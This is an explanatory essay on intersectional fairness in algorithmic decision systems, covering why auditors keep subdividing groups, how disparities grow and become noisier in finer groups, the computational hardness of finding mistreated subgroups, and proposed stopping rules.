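# Where to stop dividing groups: the infinite regress in intersectional fairness

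## Group fairness, intersectional groups and the question of where to stop

Group fairness is a way of judging decision systems, such as a program that screens job applicants or scores loan requests, by how they treat groups of people. An auditor chooses the groups, calculates a rate for each, such as the share accepted, and checks whether the rates are close. Intersectional fairness extends the check to people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women or disabled people over 60. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, say that researchers in their field agree this extension is important. Researchers agree much less on how far to take it, because an auditor can always divide a combined group again.

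The usual example of why combinations matter comes from computer science. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier (a program that sorts people into "yes" and "no") that accepts only Black men and white women. With 400 people, the numbers accepted are as follows.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
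| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

In a hypothetical example from Kearns and colleagues, a classifier accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, but no Black women and no white men. Someone who checked only the totals for each sex and each race would find nothing wrong. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party, though they add that it can happen by accident. They found similar violations when they ran standard learning methods on real data.

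### What an auditor measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that nobody should be treated worse for having. Fairness measures differ in what they compare across the groups these attributes define.

Statistical parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at about the same rate. A bank that approves 30% of men's applications comes close to it by approving 29% of women's, but not by approving 18%. The measure does not depend on which applicants would have repaid.

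Error rates do take account of what happens afterwards. Suppose a court uses a program to predict who will commit another crime, and of 200 defendants who go on to commit none, the program labels 40 as future offenders. Its false positive rate, the share of negative cases that it wrongly labels positive, is 20%. "Positive" means whatever the program is looking for, which here is a future crime. A program is fair on this measure if the rate is about the same for every group. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, recalls the best-known failure. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program widely used in US courtrooms, falsely marked Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. In lending, where a positive label means that the applicant is expected to repay, the error that hurts applicants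 is the false negative, a refusal to somebody who would have repaid.

The natural test for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no is calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.6, about six in ten turn out positive. This too can hold on average and fail inside groups. Suppose 50 men and 50 women receive a score of 0.6, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women turn out positive. The total of 60 in 100 matches the score, but the score was too low for the men, 80% of whom were positive, and too high for the women, 40% of whom were.

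A disparity is the gap between a group's rate and the rate of the whole population or of another group. Himmelreich and colleagues use it to write most of the common definitions of group fairness as one condition:

|m(G) − m(all)| < ε, for every group G

Here m is the rate the auditor has chosen, m(G) is that rate within group G, m(all) is the rate across everybody, and ε is the tolerance, a small number such as 0.05. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, the rate for women and the overall rate are both 0.5, so the disparity is zero. For Black women the rate is 0, so the disparity is 0.5, ten times the tolerance.

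Other definitions use ratios. US regulators have long worked with a four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when rates are low. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, well inside a tolerance of 0.05, but the ratio is 50%, well below the four-fifths threshold.

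Whichever form the auditor prefers, the formula applies to "every group G" but doesn't list the groups, so the auditor has to supply the list. The classifier in the table passes if the list contains men, women, Black people and white people, but it fails on all four intersectional groups (people who share a combination of values on two or more protected attributes). The number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before considering age.

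### Where intersectionality comes from

The term "intersectionality" came from law and is older than the statistical literature. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which criticised what she called the "single-axis framework" of American antidiscrimination law. Courts tended to picture race discrimination as something that happens to Black men and sex discrimination as something that happens to white women, so Black women could expect protection only where their experience matched that of either group. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), for example, a court refused to let five Black women sue as Black women. Crenshaw argued that adding Black women to the existing scheme would not be enough, because the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

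Black feminists had long been making the point. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, quote the writer Anna Julia Cooper, who wrote in 1892 that the Black American woman faced "both a woman question and a race problem". In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, wrote that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking" and that its members found it hard to separate race, class and sex oppression because they mostly experienced them at the same time.

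These writers were describing structures of power as well as combinations of attributes. *Mapping the Margins* (Crenshaw, 1991) draws on visits to shelters for battered women in Los Angeles. Many of the women of colour who came to them also faced poverty, child care responsibilities and a lack of job skills, and racial discrimination by employers and landlords made these problems worse. Help designed for better-off white women did little for them. Some shelters turned away women who spoke no English, and undocumented women avoided the police for fear of deportation. An auditor could record that such women obtained help less often, but could not tell from the low rate alone that the language rule or immigration law was behind it. Kong builds on this to argue that much work in computer science considers intersecting attributes but no longer addresses intersecting oppressions.

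A combined group can also fare better than addition would suggest, despite the phrase "greater than the sum". Gasdaglis and Madva reproduce US earnings data for 2013 in which white women earned 78% of what white men earned and Black men 75.1%. Adding the two penalties would put Black women at about 53%, but they earned 64%. Addition fails here because the gap between the sexes was 22 percentage points among white workers and only about 11 among Black workers. Since the rate for a combined group can be higher or lower than the rates for single attributes would suggest, an auditor has to measure it directly.

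Crenshaw expected the list of attributes to grow. In a footnote to her 1991 article, she calls intersectionality a provisional concept and suggests extending it to class, sexual orientation, age and colour. In the next footnote, she borrows the legal scholar Mari Matsuda's method of "asking the other question", in which someone who sees what looks like a problem of gender asks where the racism in it is, and can always go on to ask another question of that kind.

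### The regress

Suppose a screening program selects 20% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job. An auditor divides the women by race and finds that the program selects 24% of white women and 12% of Black women. The auditor had good reason to check, because an average over all women can hide bad treatment of some of them.

But the 12% rate for Black women is also an average. Among Black women, the program may select 14% of those without a disability and 4% of those with one. The 4% is itself an average over rich and poor applicants, younger and older ones, and native speakers and immigrants. Each of these divisions is a refinement, meaning that it splits existing groups into smaller ones. The reason for the first refinement is equally a reason for the next, because it applies to any group in which the system might treat some members worse than others. Anyone who wants to divide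 women by race and then stop needs a further reason to favour race over class or disability.

Gasdaglis and Madva put the same challenge to social scientists. If gender has no pure effect on earnings because its effect depends on race, then race and gender together probably have no pure effect either. They describe a 2014 experiment by Pedulla in which participants proposed a starting salary for one of four fictional applicants. Participants offered less to a straight Black man, and less to a gay white man, than to a straight white man, but they did not offer less to a gay Black man. Although this is a single experiment with invented applicants, it is enough to show that an average for Black men can combine quite different treatment of straight and gay Black men. Gasdaglis and Madva cite ten earlier writers who had noticed the regress, though writers have more often mentioned it in passing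 than examined it at length.

### Harmless and vicious regresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Having no last member is not a fault in itself. For example, every natural number has a successor, and hardly anyone considers this a problem for arithmetic.

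The claim that every event was caused by an earlier one generates a series of the same shape, but there are good physical grounds for thinking that past time is finite and cannot hold infinitely many separate events. The regress is therefore a reason to reject the claim, and philosophers call such a regress vicious. A regress can also be vicious because it defeats the purpose of a theory. If somebody explains a puzzling notion in terms of itself, and does so again at each step, the series may contain no falsehood, but a person who did not already understand the notion will never learn it from the series.

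A population of N people can be subdivided at most N − 1 times, because each step adds at least one group and the process ends with N groups of one person each. In practice the end comes much sooner. Fourteen yes-or-no attributes define 16,384 combinations, so some of them must be empty among 10,000 applicants. Estimates become unreliable even earlier. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that their variance "explodes" as an audit becomes more fine-grained. One can always name another attribute or cut age into narrower bands, but after a certain point new labels only pick out the same individuals again.

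Strictly speaking, the regress in fairness is therefore finite, since it ends at groups of one person, but this last step is of little use. A group of one has an acceptance rate of either 0% or 100%, so statistical parity between such groups would mean accepting everybody or refusing everybody, unless the decision-maker drew lots and gave each applicant the same odds. Kong points out that a demand for equal chances between individuals no longer has any evident connection with bias against women of colour, which was the original reason for dividing groups.

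Whether the regress is vicious depends on what people claim when they divide groups. If they treat each subdivision as one more question worth asking, they can answer some questions and leave others for later, and the regress is harmless. It becomes vicious when "this system is fair" means "this system is fair to every subgroup". Then nobody can establish that the system is fair to women without first establishing that it is fair to Black women, and before that to disabled Black women, and so on down to single people, where comparing groups no longer makes sense. Gasdaglis and Madva similarly hold that intersectionality faces a potentially vicious regress as a general theory but escapes it as a guide to inquiry.

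### Proposed stopping rules

An auditor who has to deliver a verdict needs a stopping rule to decide which groups to check and which further divisions to ignore. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list how finely to divide groups as one of the field's distinctive difficulties and catalogue many of the statistical answers. The main proposals follow, including some from outside statistics and some that don't use named groups.

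- Protect every group in a class that a learning algorithm can search with the data available, and multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with the tolerance, as Kearns and colleagues do.
- Require predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group of such a class, a condition called multicalibration.
- Fix a list of attributes and limit the ratio of outcome probabilities between any two combinations of them, however small, which is known as differential fairness.
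- Stop where the data can no longer separate a real disparity from chance, using hypothesis tests such as those of Himmelreich and colleagues or, for very small groups, the Bayesian test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).
- Check the groups that legislators, courts or the wider society already recognise as targets of discrimination.
- Compare individuals instead of groups, and treat people alike when they are alike in the respects that matter for the decision.
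- Improve results for whichever group fares worst, without recording anybody's protected attributes.
- Give every group a level of performance that is good enough, whether or not the levels are equal.
- Keep the list of groups open, as Gasdaglis and Madva recommend, and let evidence of injustice decide which division to examine next.
- Turn from dividing groups to the structures that produce the disparities, the course that Kong favours.

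## Why finer groups show disparities at least as large

When an auditor divides groups more finely, the largest disparity stays the same or grows. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the subgroups' rates range at least as widely as the groups' rates do. Rates in small groups also vary more by chance. And an auditor who can define groups after seeing the results will always find one that did badly.

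A population disparity is a difference between groups in the rates a system would produce over an unlimited number of cases. A sample disparity is a difference between groups in the cases the auditor has, and it can appear even when the population disparity is zero. Either kind may or may not be unjust. Most measures treat fairness as equality, as Himmelreich and colleagues note, but on a rival view fairness requires only that everybody gets enough. On that view, a program that is 99% accurate for one group and 95% accurate for another may be fair to both.

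### The averaging argument

In the previous section's screening example, men and women both have a rate of 20%. If two thirds of the women are white, the women's rate is the weighted average of 24% for white women and 12% for Black women, since ⅔ × 24 + ⅓ × 12 = 20. If one in five Black women has a disability, the 12% is in turn the weighted average of 14% for Black women without a disability and 4% for those with one. The largest deviation from the overall rate of 20% is zero when the groups are men and women, 8 percentage points when women are also divided by race, and 16 when Black women are further divided by disability.

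It could not have gone the other way. Let m be the overall rate, and let a group G split into subgroups G₁ to Gₙ, which hold shares w₁ to wₙ of its members. The shares add up to 1, so

m(G) − m = w₁(m(G₁) − m) + … + wₙ(m(Gₙ) − m)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the subgroups' deviations. An average cannot be further from zero than the furthest number in it, so at least one subgroup deviates from the overall rate at least as much as G does. Applying this to the group that deviates most proves the claim.

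The largest deviation stays the same only if all subgroups of the worst group have the same rate and no subgroup of another group deviates more. If the rates within the worst group differed, one of its subgroups would deviate more than the group itself. In the example, the figure would have stayed at 8 points if the program had selected 12% of Black women with a disability and 12% of those without, and if no other subgroup had a rate below 12% or above 28%.

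Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, extend the argument to accuracy and to false positive and false negative rates. Only the cases counted in the shares change. For a false positive rate, for example, they are shares of the group's truly negative cases. The argument holds for both populations and samples because it uses only the definition of a rate.

This argument covers only nested divisions, however. If an auditor switches from dividing by race to dividing by disability, the new groups are not subdivisions of the old ones, and the largest disparity may well fall. Even when the divisions are nested, a particular gap can narrow or change direction, as an example below will show.

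If a program accepts a share p of all applicants, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome across people is p(1 − p), however the auditor groups them. Part of this variance lies between groups and the rest within them, and dividing the groups further can only move variance from within groups to between them. It is therefore risky to correct disparities at one level of grouping and ignore differences within those groups. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), which splits unfairness in a comparable way, reports that training methods designed to remove unfairness between groups sometimes increased it within them, which could make overall unfairness worse than with ordinary training.

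### A guarantee from fine groups to coarse ones

Read in reverse, the averaging argument is good news: if no fine group deviates by more than some amount, no coarse group does either. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proved a version of this for ratios. They call a system ε-differentially fair if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | s′) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and every two combinations of protected attributes, s and s′, that occur in the population. P(y | s) is the probability of outcome y for people with combination s. If ε is zero, all combinations have the same probabilities. If ε is 0.223, every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, which extends the four-fifths rule to all combinations. The bound applies to refusals as well as acceptances, so it can be stricter than it looks. A lender that refuses 1% of one group and 3% of another accepts 99% and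 97%, yet its ε is about 1.1, the logarithm of 3.

According to the theorem, a system that meets the bound for every combination of gender, race and nationality also meets it, with the same ε, for any subset of those attributes, such as gender alone. The probability of an outcome for women is a weighted average of the probabilities for the finer groups of women. The highest probability among coarse groups therefore cannot exceed the highest among finer groups, and the lowest among coarse groups cannot be below the lowest among finer groups, so the ratio of highest to lowest cannot be larger for the coarse groups. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who bounds the ratios among the 1,024 full combinations has also bounded them for all 59,048 groups that can be defined by specifying one or more of the attributes.

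Foulds and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a hypothetical university, whose admission figures they adapted from a medical study.

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

Applicants of gender A do better within each race but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because three quarters of them belong to race 2, whose applicants the university admits less often. ε still behaves as the theorem requires, at 0.233 for gender, 0.867 for race and 1.511 for the two combined. The population's mix can distort coarse comparisons in other settings too. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), on systems that give a set of likely answers instead of one, makes the same point: a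 guarantee about how often those sets contain the truth for coarse groups may conceal large differences within those groups.

As Foulds and colleagues say, their measure does not determine whether a gap comes from discrimination, and applicants' own choices about where to apply might explain the reversal. Where such a factor is known, they propose comparing people who share the same value of it, such as applicants to the same department. By default, though, they treat gaps as suspect, because they think differences in measured merit often reflect poverty, racism and other unfair conditions. The theorem does not depend on this claim about society.

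In real data the growth can be steep. In US census records on income, Foulds and colleagues found an ε of 1.03 for gender, 1.75 for gender and race, and 1.98 once they added nationality. This means the most unequal pair of groups differed by a factor of about 2.8, then 5.8, then 7.2. The rule that finer groups show disparities at least as large applies to unweighted measures. A measure that multiplies each disparity by the group's size fell slightly, from 0.066 to 0.060, when they added race to gender in data about COMPAS, the courtroom program.

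Small disparities between coarse groups don't guarantee small disparities between finer ones, as the classifier that accepted only Black men and white women shows. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee. It derives probabilistic limits on intersectional unfairness from data on single attributes and how independent those attributes are. In the simplest case, race and sex are independent both among all applicants and among those accepted. The acceptance rate for Black women is then the rate for Black people times the rate for women, divided by the overall rate. If all three are 50%, Black women's rate must also be 50%. This doesn't hold for that classifier because race determines sex among the people it accepts.

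### Disparities that come from chance

Suppose a program makes one decision about each of 10,000 people, with a 10% chance of error whatever the person's attributes, so the true error rate is the same for every group. An auditor uses k yes-or-no attributes to divide the people into 2ᵏ groups of equal size, then looks for the group with the highest observed error rate.

| Attributes | Groups | People per group | Standard error | Worst observed error rate |
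|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.85 points | about 11% |
| 6 | 64 | about 156 | 2.4 points | about 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | 9.5 points | about 50% |

The standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. For a group of n people it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is 0.85 percentage points for each of the eight groups and 2.4 for each of the 64. With groups this large, the observed rates roughly follow a bell curve. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, which gives 10 + 1.42 × 0.85, or 11.2%. The highest of 64 draws lies about 2.34 standard errors above the mean, which gives 10 + 2.34 × 2.4, or 15.6%.

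For groups of ten the bell curve is a poor approximation, so it is better to calculate the probabilities exactly. A program with a 10% error rate has a 0.16% chance of making five or more mistakes among ten people, so among 1,024 groups we would expect about 1.7 such groups. The chance of six or more mistakes is 0.015%, or 0.15 expected groups, so the worst group will most likely have exactly five errors. About 357 groups will have no errors, since 0.9¹⁰ is 35%. The auditor would therefore report error rates from 0% to 50% for a program that treats every group identically. The five people in the worst group did suffer real mistakes, as did about 995 others, but their attributes did not cause those mistakes.

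Adding attributes increases the number of groups and shrinks each one. The shrinking affects the measured disparity more. Between the first row and the second, the standard error nearly triples, while the multiplier rises from 1.42 to 2.34.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects summary measures in general. For the variance of rates across groups, they derive an exact relation:

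expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the last row of the table, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.009, so an auditor should expect a spread of about 9.5 points from sampling alone. The researchers also simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tried, including the gap between the best and worst group, came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. They warn that this steady growth depends on the groups being of equal size, as they are in the table. A few large groups and one tiny one can be as misleading as many medium-sized groups.

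Lum and colleagues' correction subtracts the sampling variance. They tried it on a program that predicts income from census records, comparing true positive rates (the share of high earners the program identified) by race and by age. Before the correction, the rates seemed to differ with high confidence. Afterwards, the range of plausible values for the difference included zero. The evidence for a disparity was therefore weaker than it had looked, though the program may still treat the groups unequally. They add that a small measured disparity does not guarantee that a system is fair, and that no measurement can settle whether the auditor chose the right groups.

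*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" to mean the point at which uncertainty exceeds the disparity an auditor is trying to measure. In the example above, a real gap of 5 points would be smaller than one standard error in any group of fewer than 36 people. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of programs that predict disease, had this problem. Its largest gaps in error rates were at intersections, with race and type of insurance together averaging 0.70 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But the auditors had planned significance tests only for single attributes, so they did not present the intersectional gaps as findings. Even among the 15 single attributes, 12 had too little data to confirm a gap of the size observed. Some of the gaps may be real, but the audit could not determine which.

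### What fairness would look like at each level

Chance alone makes rates differ between groups, so an auditor needs to know how much variation to expect from a fair system. Filippi and colleagues calculate this for every level of detail at once, in what they call a fractal approach. They represent the groups defined by three yes-or-no attributes as parts of a cube. Each corner is a full combination, such as young Black women. An edge leaves one attribute unspecified, a face leaves two unspecified, and the whole cube is the entire population. More attributes give a cube of more dimensions. They number the levels from finest to broadest, starting with the corners at level 0.

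If the system is perfectly fair in the population and the groups at each level are equally large, each step to a coarser level doubles the group size and so halves the variance of the observed rates. On a logarithmic scale, the variances form a straight line. The standard errors in the table above follow the same rule, since three more attributes multiply the variance by eight. A system with real disparities shows more variance than this, so the researchers divide the observed variance by the predicted variance. A fair system would give a ratio near 1.

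They tested the idea on artificial data with ten attributes and 1,024 finest groups, sampling 100 people from each. When every group had a success rate of 50%, the ratio at the finest level was 0.98. They then lowered the rate in 100 groups and raised it in another 100. A shift of 10 points brought the ratio to 1.73, and a shift of 40 points brought it to 13.34. With the larger shifts, the line also bent. They hope the position of the bend might one day help locate the source of a bias.

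From this they conclude that fairness "propagates up" and bias "propagates down", and that developers should start with the finest groups. The first claim is the averaging theorem. The second is true in the sense that a disparity in a coarse group implies one at least as large in some finer group. But the word "fractal" suggests a pattern that repeats at every scale, which nothing guarantees, and the researchers themselves say that their framework is not a fractal in the mathematical sense. For example, if every combination of ten attributes is equally common, a classifier that accepts people with an even number of them accepts exactly half of every group defined by nine attributes or fewer, and either all or none of every group defined by all ten. An audit of the coarser groups would find no disparity.

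### When the finest groups are too small

The theorem about differential fairness concerns true probabilities, which an auditor can only estimate. Foulds and colleagues prove that the estimate for a group becomes reliable as the number of people in that group grows, so a large dataset doesn't help if the group is tiny. They expect two or three attributes to be enough for most purposes, with between 4 and 32 groups and usually enough data in each, but three can already be too many. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports that the smallest group in the census data had 9,216 people with gender alone, 963 with nationality added, and 5 with race added as well. If the program selects none of those five, the estimated ratio is infinite or undefined.

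If we leave out the smallest groups, the guarantee for coarse groups no longer holds. Suppose a program selects 50% of the people in each group that remains, and the omitted groups contain 30% of all women. If it selects only 10% of those women, the overall rate for women is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%, well below the 50% rate in every remaining group.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, therefore put broad groups such as "all women" on the list alongside the larger intersectional ones. They also prove a limit on how far the disparity in a sample can differ from the real one. Apart from a term for the complexity of the model, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so adding groups to the list raises it only slightly as long as none of them is small.

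In their experiments, a fairness requirement did not reliably help groups below that size. They trained one program without any fairness requirement and another with theirs, then compared each group's disparity on new data. Large groups did consistently better under the second program. For small groups, the improvement varied widely and clustered around zero or below. Equalising rates among a handful of people in the training data mostly fits the program to accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data.

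Kim and colleagues also give a numerical example that seems to contradict the averaging theorem. Two attributes, a and b, define four groups of ten people. The program accepts nine of the ten in both groups where a is 0 and one of the ten in both groups where a is 1, so the overall rate is 50%. The four small groups get a disparity score of only 0.1, while dividing by a alone gives 0.4. The low score comes entirely from multiplying each small group's deviation by its quarter share of the population. Without that weighting, the small groups also deviate by 0.4, so refinement leaves the largest deviation unchanged, which is consistent with the theorem.

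### Groups chosen after the fact

An auditor can produce a huge disparity even with perfect data. Kearns and colleagues observe that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. In the example with 10,000 people, about 1,000 receive a wrong decision. Treated as a group, they have an error rate of 100%, compared with 10% overall, and this 90-point deviation is the largest possible for any group.

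The group can be identified only after the program has made its decisions. Although all 1,000 errors are real and not sampling noise, the disparity therefore gives no information about how the program will treat the next 10,000 people, and no reason to think that it singles anybody out. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, which is building a model around the quirks of one dataset.

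An auditor can make a milder version of this mistake by accident. An auditor who tries thousands of descriptions, such as left-handed widowers under 40 from one district, will eventually find one that fits many of the errors. The description uses ordinary attributes and looks like a discovery. But if the program has a 10% error rate for everybody, its error rate for new people who fit the description will also be about 10%. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier method by Zhang and Neill, which searched all possible subgroups. A disparity that reappears in fresh data, for a group the auditor described beforehand, is much better evidence of a real difference.

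Dividing down to single people has the same result as collecting the errors into one group. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no prediction about one person is either right or wrong. Each person's error rate is therefore 0% or 100%. If a program is wrong about 10% of people, the largest deviation from the overall error rate is 90 points, and if it is wrong about 1%, the largest deviation is 99 points. Measured person by person, the worst disparity grows as the program improves, and disappears only if the program never makes a mistake.

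## Why the dividing has to stop, and why every stopping point is disputed

An auditor has reasons to stop dividing groups long before reaching individuals. There become too many groups to search, fairness under one way of dividing people can rule out fairness under another, and when groups are very narrowly defined, nobody can complain on behalf of a group. But these reasons don't show exactly where to stop, and Kong argues that any stopping point an auditor picks can be challenged as arbitrary.

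### Counting the groups

Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion combinations (2³⁰), as Kong points out. If the data covered everybody on Earth, the average combination would hold about eight people. Shorter lists also produce many groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for Europe from only six attributes, and adding age in five bands would raise the number to 12,960. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, start from the options a census or social survey might offer: six for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. They count "over one thousand categories", and the full product is 2,520.

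These figures count only groups that specify every attribute. An auditor may also care about groups that leave some attributes open, such as disabled women of any race. An attribute with K values has K + 1 settings, because "any" is a setting too, so p such attributes have (K + 1)ᵖ combinations of settings. One of these sets every attribute to "any" and describes the whole population, which leaves (K + 1)ᵖ − 1 groups. Foulds and colleagues give the same number as a sum over how many attributes a group specifies. Counted this way, the European list gives 14,039 groups and thirty yes-or-no attributes give about 206 trillion.

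The trouble with full combinations is that most are empty and the rest are tiny. A computer can quickly list the ones that contain anybody, because data on 10,000 people can fill at most 10,000 of the billion combinations. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) cites both the exponential growth and the shortage of samples as reasons why auditors cannot simply treat each intersection as a new protected attribute and use ordinary methods.

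Broader groups are often large enough to measure, and measuring all of them at once takes little data. Kearns and colleagues note that the amount needed grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. By a standard statistical bound, about 7,300 people are enough to estimate, for all 206 trillion groups, what share of the population both belongs to the group and receives a "yes". With 95% confidence, every estimate will be within 5 percentage points of the true share. That margin is too wide for a group that makes up 1% of the population, but it is useful for large groups. The auditor still has to find the badly treated group among the trillions. Checking them one by one at a million groups a second would take six and a half years, or about 385,000 years with forty attributes.

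### Finding the group is a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues asked whether a search could avoid checking the groups one by one. They proved that the search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning theory. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules, such as "disabled and over 60". If some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin toss, though perhaps by less. The problem is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule fits the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small edge is enough.

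To turn an audit into such a problem, the auditor uses the classifier's own decisions as the labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone. Suppose a program accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 60 of the 200 who are disabled and over 60. It must then have accepted 440 of the other 800. Now predict "refused" for everybody in the group and "accepted" for everybody else. The prediction is right about 140 people in the group and 440 outside it, or 58% of the total, where a coin toss would be right about 50%. In general, if the group makes up a share α of the applicants and its acceptance rate differs from the overall 50% by β, then

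accuracy = ½ + 2αβ

which here is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. A large group that fares badly therefore always makes the decisions partly predictable.

The formula also works in reverse. If a learner finds a rule that correctly predicts 58% of the decisions, αβ must be 0.04, so the people for whom the rule predicts refusal fare worse than average. The product αβ is the size-weighted disparity that Kearns and colleagues compare with their tolerance. Any method that solves the learning problem therefore solves the auditing problem, and vice versa. The same argument applies to false positive rates, except that the auditor looks only at people who are truly negative.

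Kearns and colleagues prove the theorem for classifiers that accept half the population. If a program accepted 90%, someone who always predicted "accepted" would be right 90% of the time without having found any group, though the auditor can correct for this by giving acceptances and refusals equal total weight. The weighting by group size matters more. If the program refuses all five members of a tiny group among the 1,000 applicants, αβ is only 0.0025 and the accuracy rises to only 50.5%, so a learner may never detect the group.

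The equivalence means that auditing is hard, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women helps show why. Neither race nor sex alone helps predict its decisions, so the auditor has no suspicious single attribute to start from. With two attributes, the auditor can try all four combinations. But if there are fifty attributes and the mistreated group is defined by a combination of ten, there are about ten billion ways to choose the ten.

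That illustration does not rule out a cleverer method. But Kearns and colleagues combine their equivalence with earlier results from learning theory to show that, under standard assumptions, no method can always find the group in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds both for groups defined by a combination of yes-or-no attributes and for groups defined by a halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted attributes and applies a cutoff.

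The theorem establishes that some populations are hard to audit, but a particular bank's customers may not be. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) ties the hardness result to the "distribution-free" setting, in which a method has to work whatever the data look like. On real data, ordinary learning methods often succeed at problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor who finds a mistreated group can show it to anybody, but cannot conclude from a failed search that no such group exists.

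The theorem also depends on unproved assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly, and researchers were still relying on such assumptions in late 2026. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the best-fitting halfspace as NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. It adds that experts believe learning halfspaces from data with some wrong labels is intractable unless the data have a helpful shape. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that no fast method can tell linear equations containing small errors from random numbers. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) shows that if a strong form of this assumption holds, no polynomial-time method can learn every rule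 that uses only log N of N attributes, or about ten in a thousand, even when the rule fits every example perfectly. Through the equivalence, this suggests that groups defined by arbitrary rules on a handful of attributes are also hard to find.

When the attributes follow a bell curve, Klivans and colleagues can learn halfspaces efficiently even if some of the data are corrupted. But *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves, again from a cryptographic assumption, that even with bell-curve attributes, no polynomial-time method can reliably detect a halfspace whose advantage over guessing is small enough.

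### Fair for one classification, biased for another

Even if an auditor had unlimited computing power and could list every group, a program might still be unable to treat them all fairly. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, shows this for calibration, the match between scores and outcomes. In one example, he classifies six people by sex, race and sexual orientation.

| Person | Sex | Race | Orientation | Outcome |
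|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Black | Gay | Positive |
| 2 | Man | Latino | Straight | Positive |
| 3 | Man | White | Straight | Negative |
| 4 | Woman | Black | Straight | Negative |
| 5 | Woman | Latina | Gay | Negative |
| 6 | Woman | White | Straight | Positive |

A program that scores everybody 0.5 is calibrated for race and orientation, since half of each group is positive, but not for sex, since two thirds of the men and one third of the women are positive. Scoring the men ⅔ and the women ⅓ would make the program calibrated for sex, but no longer for race.

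No other imperfect set of scores works either. Each racial group has one positive and one negative member, so calibration by race requires either that both score 0.5 or that both get the correct score of 1 or 0. The same is true of the two gay people, 1 and 5. If person 1 scored 0.5, so would 5, and so would 2, who shares 5's race. But 1 and 2 are both positive men, so even if 3 also scored 0.5, two thirds of the men with that score would be positive instead of half. Person 1 must therefore have the correct score, and so must 4, 5 and 2. The remaining two, 3 and 6, can't score 0.5 either, because 3 would be the only man with that score and he is negative. So only a program that predicts everybody perfectly is calibrated for all three classifications.

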